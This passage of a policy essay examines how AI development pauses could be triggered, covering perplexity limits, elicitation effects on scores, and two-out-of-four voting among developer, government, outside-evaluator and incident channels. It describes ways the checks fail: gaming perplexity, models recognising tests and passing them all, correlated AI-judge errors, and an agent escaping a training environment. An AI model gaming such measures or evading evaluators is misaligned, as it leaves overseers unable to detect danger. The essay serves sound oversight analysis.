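Karnofsky doubts such an agreement is possible now, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. One company outside the agreement could recreate much of the original problem if it was close enough to catch up. The further behind it was, the longer the others could wait.

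### When revising a threshold is justified

A ban on changing thresholds would also be a mistake. The companies wrote the first thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and probably set some of them in the wrong place. Anthropic later judged that the self-copying abilities it had listed in 2023 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. If that judgment was right, holding to the original rule could have led to an unnecessary pause.

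Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can also divert staff from more useful safety work. People who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A burdensome rule with little benefit may also turn colleagues and the public against safety measures in general. Karnofsky would rather change a bad rule early and openly than abandon it once it becomes inconvenient. This is a fair defence of acting in February 2026, before any model had forced a decision.

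The Babcock and Wilcox owners had operating data, a published analysis and a regulator's approval before they raised their trip setpoint. By that standard, Anthropic had good grounds for testing less often, since it had a year of experience with the shorter interval. Its decision about self-copying rested on a plausible judgement, but the change log contains no data to support it. Dropping the sixfold margin was harder to justify, because the company knew too little to choose a margin and removed the number without showing that a smaller one was safe.

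Anthropic stopped promising a unilateral pause because it had concluded that rivals and governments were unlikely to follow, not because it had learned that the dangers were smaller. That may be a good reason to change what one company promises, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. Anthropic partly recognises this in version 3.0 of its policy, which keeps the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

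Companies could make honest revisions easier to recognise by publishing the evidence for each one and keeping the old threshold in force until an independent reviewer had examined the change. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided part of this protection by requiring training to stay paused until the board approved a replacement for an overcautious test.

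## Which measurements could trigger an AI pause, and whether they can vote

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such a limit needs a measurable quantity, just as a reactor trip needs a pressure or a water level. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that perplexity alone would miss much of what makes a model dangerous, which raises the question of whether several measurements could vote.

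### The proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep building AI without giving up human control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, its two principles are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

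OpenAI's chief scientist had described the mechanism eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

A trigger of this kind would set the condition for restarting as well as for stopping. OpenAI had no such standard ready in August and had to define its security requirements while work was on hold. However, as Constantin notes, the November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule.

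### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N],

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one, and so on. The quantity inside the square brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.

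Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

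Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It changes smoothly and does not run out of difficult questions as an exam does. The tester reads the model's probabilities directly, so the result depends much less on clever prompting. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training.

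The timing of a trip would still be hard to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

When progress is faster, the same measurement error shifts the date of a trip by less. An error of 0.01 would have shifted it by more than five months at the earlier rate and would now shift it by about three weeks. But three weeks may be enough for a developer to finish a training run that the limit should have stopped. The 13 readings come from a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits the set is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

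### Comparing two developers' scores

The same limit on perplexity per token could be strict for one company and loose for another, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token.

For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 0.90 and 0.69. A rule that requires a pause below 0.70 would stop only the second model's developer.

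Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was not hard. The developers would also have to measure loss on the same text, because code is more predictable than most prose. An outside body could keep that text secret, since a model trained on it would score well without being more capable in general.

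### Objections to a perplexity limit

Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can greatly improve the model without changing that score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to make this point.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
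| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and tests on one scale of difficulty, so it can estimate a score for a model that has taken only some of the tests.

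A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. If the dangerous level had been a capability score of 145, the limit would have paused GPT-4.5 unnecessarily and failed to pause o3. Moving the limit could not have fixed both errors, because any value that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would therefore have detected hardly any of the progress in that period.

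Developers could also game the measure, as Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. A crude way is to make a model reserve 10% of its probability for nonsense tokens. Every correct token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.70 would score 0.805, though it would almost always prefer the same tokens. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice this, but subtler changes to the training data would be harder to find. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

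A third objection applies even to an honest developer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the pause finding better training methods, and might then move through the next range much faster when the limit rose.

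A limit on training compute would have these problems too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A pause trigger set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed those models.

Kaplan's evidence against using perplexity alone is strong. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers, since a very low loss would indicate a capable model. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but most of the figures in this argument describe OpenAI's models.

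### How the test setup changes a score

Testing the finished model includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but the test setup adds another source of error. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher result, and Mowshowitz quoted both in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

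If developers had agreed to pause at 85%, the same model would have triggered a pause with one setup and stayed well below the limit with the other. If two pressure gauges in a reactor disagreed this much, technicians would look for a fault. Here both scores may be right, because the standard setup measures what Astra can do under the same conditions as other models, while the adapted one measures what it can do with its makers' help.

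Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which differed in how well engineers had optimised the prompts, tools and surrounding software. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI testing, also counts the test conditions as part of an evaluation.

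For a pause trigger, the higher score is usually safer to use, because a thief or a determined customer could adapt the setup too. But the highest score also depends on how many setups the testers try. If a model averages 70% and results vary between setups with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten attempts will average about 85%. A limit at 85% would then trip about half the time, even though the model's typical score is 15 points lower.

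Developers can deal with this by specifying the setup, or the amount of effort testers may spend on it, before anyone sees the results. They also need to choose a limit that suits that procedure. An 85% limit designed for the standard setup would be much stricter if it were applied to the best of ten adapted setups.

### Four possible channels

Voting among four channels protects a reactor from one bad instrument. An AI equivalent might use the following sources:

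- the developer's own tests
- tests by a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute
- tests by an outside evaluator, such as METR
- incidents when people use the model, inside the company or outside it

The developer knows the model best and can test it first, but it also has a commercial reason to find that no pause is needed. Its tests can be elaborate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes simulations in which novices attempt key steps of a biological attack with or without a model's help, to measure how much the model improves the novices' chances of success.

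A government institute does not depend on the developer's sales, but it may depend on the developer for access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on a 2024 release, argued that the UK institute seemed to have had only shallow access to that model. Testers with shallow access may miss abilities that users later find. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

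Outside evaluators have a similar problem with evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. Those conclusions could have counted as a vote on whether to pause, but outsiders could not have checked the reasons for them.

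Incidents do not depend on a test being realistic. OpenAI's July breach led to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. But incidents may give no warning until the harm has begun.

### A two-out-of-four rule in practice

To illustrate how these channels might work together, suppose that when a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, the developer's tests detect this 80% of the time, each of the two outside testers detects it 70% of the time, and incidents reveal it 30% of the time. Suppose also that when a model is safe, each set of tests gives a false alarm 10% of the time and incidents do so 5% of the time.

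The first two columns of results show how often each rule misses a dangerous model. In the second column, 20% of dangerous models hide their abilities from all three sets of tests but can still cause incidents.

| Rule for pausing | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 20% fool every test | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests alone | 20% | 36% | 10% |
| Any one of four | 1.3% | 15% | 31% |
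| Any two of four | 13% | 30% | 4.0% |
| Any two of three tests, before use | 17% | 34% | 2.8% |
| Two tests, or incidents alone | 12% | 24% | 7.7% |

If errors are independent, two-out-of-four voting produces fewer missed dangers and fewer spurious pauses than the developer alone. It reduces missed dangers much less than it would in a reactor, because the tests miss 30% of what they look for, a far higher failure rate than a pressure transmitter's.

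If a dangerous model can pass every test, an incident provides the only correct signal, and the three mistaken channels outvote it. Letting a serious incident trigger a pause by itself reduces missed dangers from 30% to 24%, but nearly doubles the share of safe models paused.

How strongly a lone incident signal indicates danger depends on whether dangerous models can reliably pass the tests. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a model has three clean test results followed by an incident signal. If errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous is only 0.15%, because the clean results are good evidence of safety. If 20% of dangerous models pass every test, the chance is about 1.8%, roughly twelve times as high.

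A developer could also respond less drastically to one vote than to two, much as a Westinghouse reactor's ordinary pressure controls respond before the trip. Under the independence assumptions, the chance of danger is about 0.4% after exactly one vote and 18% after two or more. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a $200 billion loss, preventing that loss would be worth up to about $90 million after one vote and $3.6 billion after two or more. One vote could therefore justify extra testing or a pause in a single workload, while two could justify the two-week pause that cost about $1 billion in the earlier example.

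### When a channel has no access

A two-out-of-four rule cannot trigger a pause if only one of the four channels has access to the model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was markedly more capable than anything Anthropic had released. If only the developer tested such a model, even a clear warning would count as just one of the two votes needed for a pause.

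The rule would have to treat a missing tester as either bypassed or tripped, like a failed reactor channel. Treating missing testers as bypassed would reward a developer for keeping them out. Counting each tester still missing after a deadline as a vote to pause would give the developer a reason to let them in, but it would also give testers power over the timetable, and they could cause an unneeded pause by being slow.

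Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a partial solution. The company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would serve as outside channels and see a model before release. They would still rely on the company's systems and data, so an error in that data could mislead all of them.

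### What could mislead several channels at once

Shared test questions are the simplest common cause. If three organisations use the same benchmark and its questions have leaked into the training data, all three will overestimate the model, which would produce a false alarm that voting could not prevent. If the benchmark leaves out an important ability, all three will miss it.

Several tests can also become too easy at the same time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety policies because companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some level. A test that has become as easy as ExploitBench was for Astra cannot support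 that argument. The essay suggests measuring models on unsolved problems instead, which are harder to exhaust or leak. But a model that fails to solve one may still be able to do easier, dangerous tasks.

Weak elicitation can make every tester miss the same ability. If nobody has yet found the prompts or software that bring it out, four organisations may all report that the model lacks it. Giving them different tests would help less than having at least one team develop its own setup and put much more effort into it.

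The most serious common cause of failure is a model recognising that it is being tested, because this can defeat tests that have nothing else in common. In the *Perplexity and Intelligence* post, Pachocki expects that as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, models will become more aware of evaluation and training, and current methods of checking their alignment will get worse. The measurements would then become less reliable closer to the limit, like a reactor pressure gauge whose error grew as pressure approached the setpoint. An engineer would respond to such a gauge by lowering the setpoint.

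### Correlated errors among language models

Language models increasingly grade test answers and monitor other models. If four evaluators used AI judges that made the same mistakes, their votes would not be independent, even with independently written test questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, drawn from two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

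Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Judges from three leading developers may therefore be less independent than they appear.

The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the beta-factor model because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. When judges can only answer "safe" or "dangerous", two wrong judges always agree, so designers need to know how often both fail on the same case.

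Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that comes closer to this. It corrects for the agreement that one would expect from two models' accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, but a simpler calculation shows the idea. Take two judges that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of questions, three times as often as independent judges would be.

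Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend is troubling for oversight because developers are most likely to rely on AI judges when models are too capable for people to check.

Both studies mainly used questions with known answers, and AI judges may make a different pattern of errors when deciding whether an action is dangerous. Developers can measure that pattern by planting known examples of misbehaviour and recording which ones each judge misses. Until they do, they should count several AI judges as much less than several independent votes. A human reviewer, or a simple rule that flags any unexpected network connection, is more likely than another AI judge to fail in a different way.

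### Published proposals that use several indicators

Pachocki originally proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", without naming the others. Kaplan suggested a more specific set, which according to Faisal combines a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic has also published three measurements of its own work: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The measurements are meant to inform the public and governments, and no particular value requires the company to act.

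None of these proposals specifies limits for its indicators or how many must exceed them to trigger a pause. Existing policies usually join their conditions with "or". OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, for example, requires only one of two abilities.

Voting among Kaplan's three indicators would be a mistake, because they measure different things. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a model that could reliably evade its monitors would not trigger a pause if its capability score and its effect on research were both below their limits. Reactors avoid this problem by voting separately on each quantity, so a dangerous pressure trips the reactor even if the water level is normal.

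The same arrangement could work for AI, with several evaluators voting on each indicator and any one indicator able to cause a pause. Adding indicators would produce more false alarms. If the votes on three indicators each wrongly paused 4% of safe models, independently of one another, about 11.5% of safe models would be paused.

Some proposals do not depend on testing how dangerous a model is. Faisal describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using an internal model that advances the frontier for AI research. In the same comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, followed by delays of this kind, because limits on individual models would let companies keep accumulating better training methods. A fixed delay holds up safe and dangerous models alike, and someone still has to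 decide which models advance the frontier.
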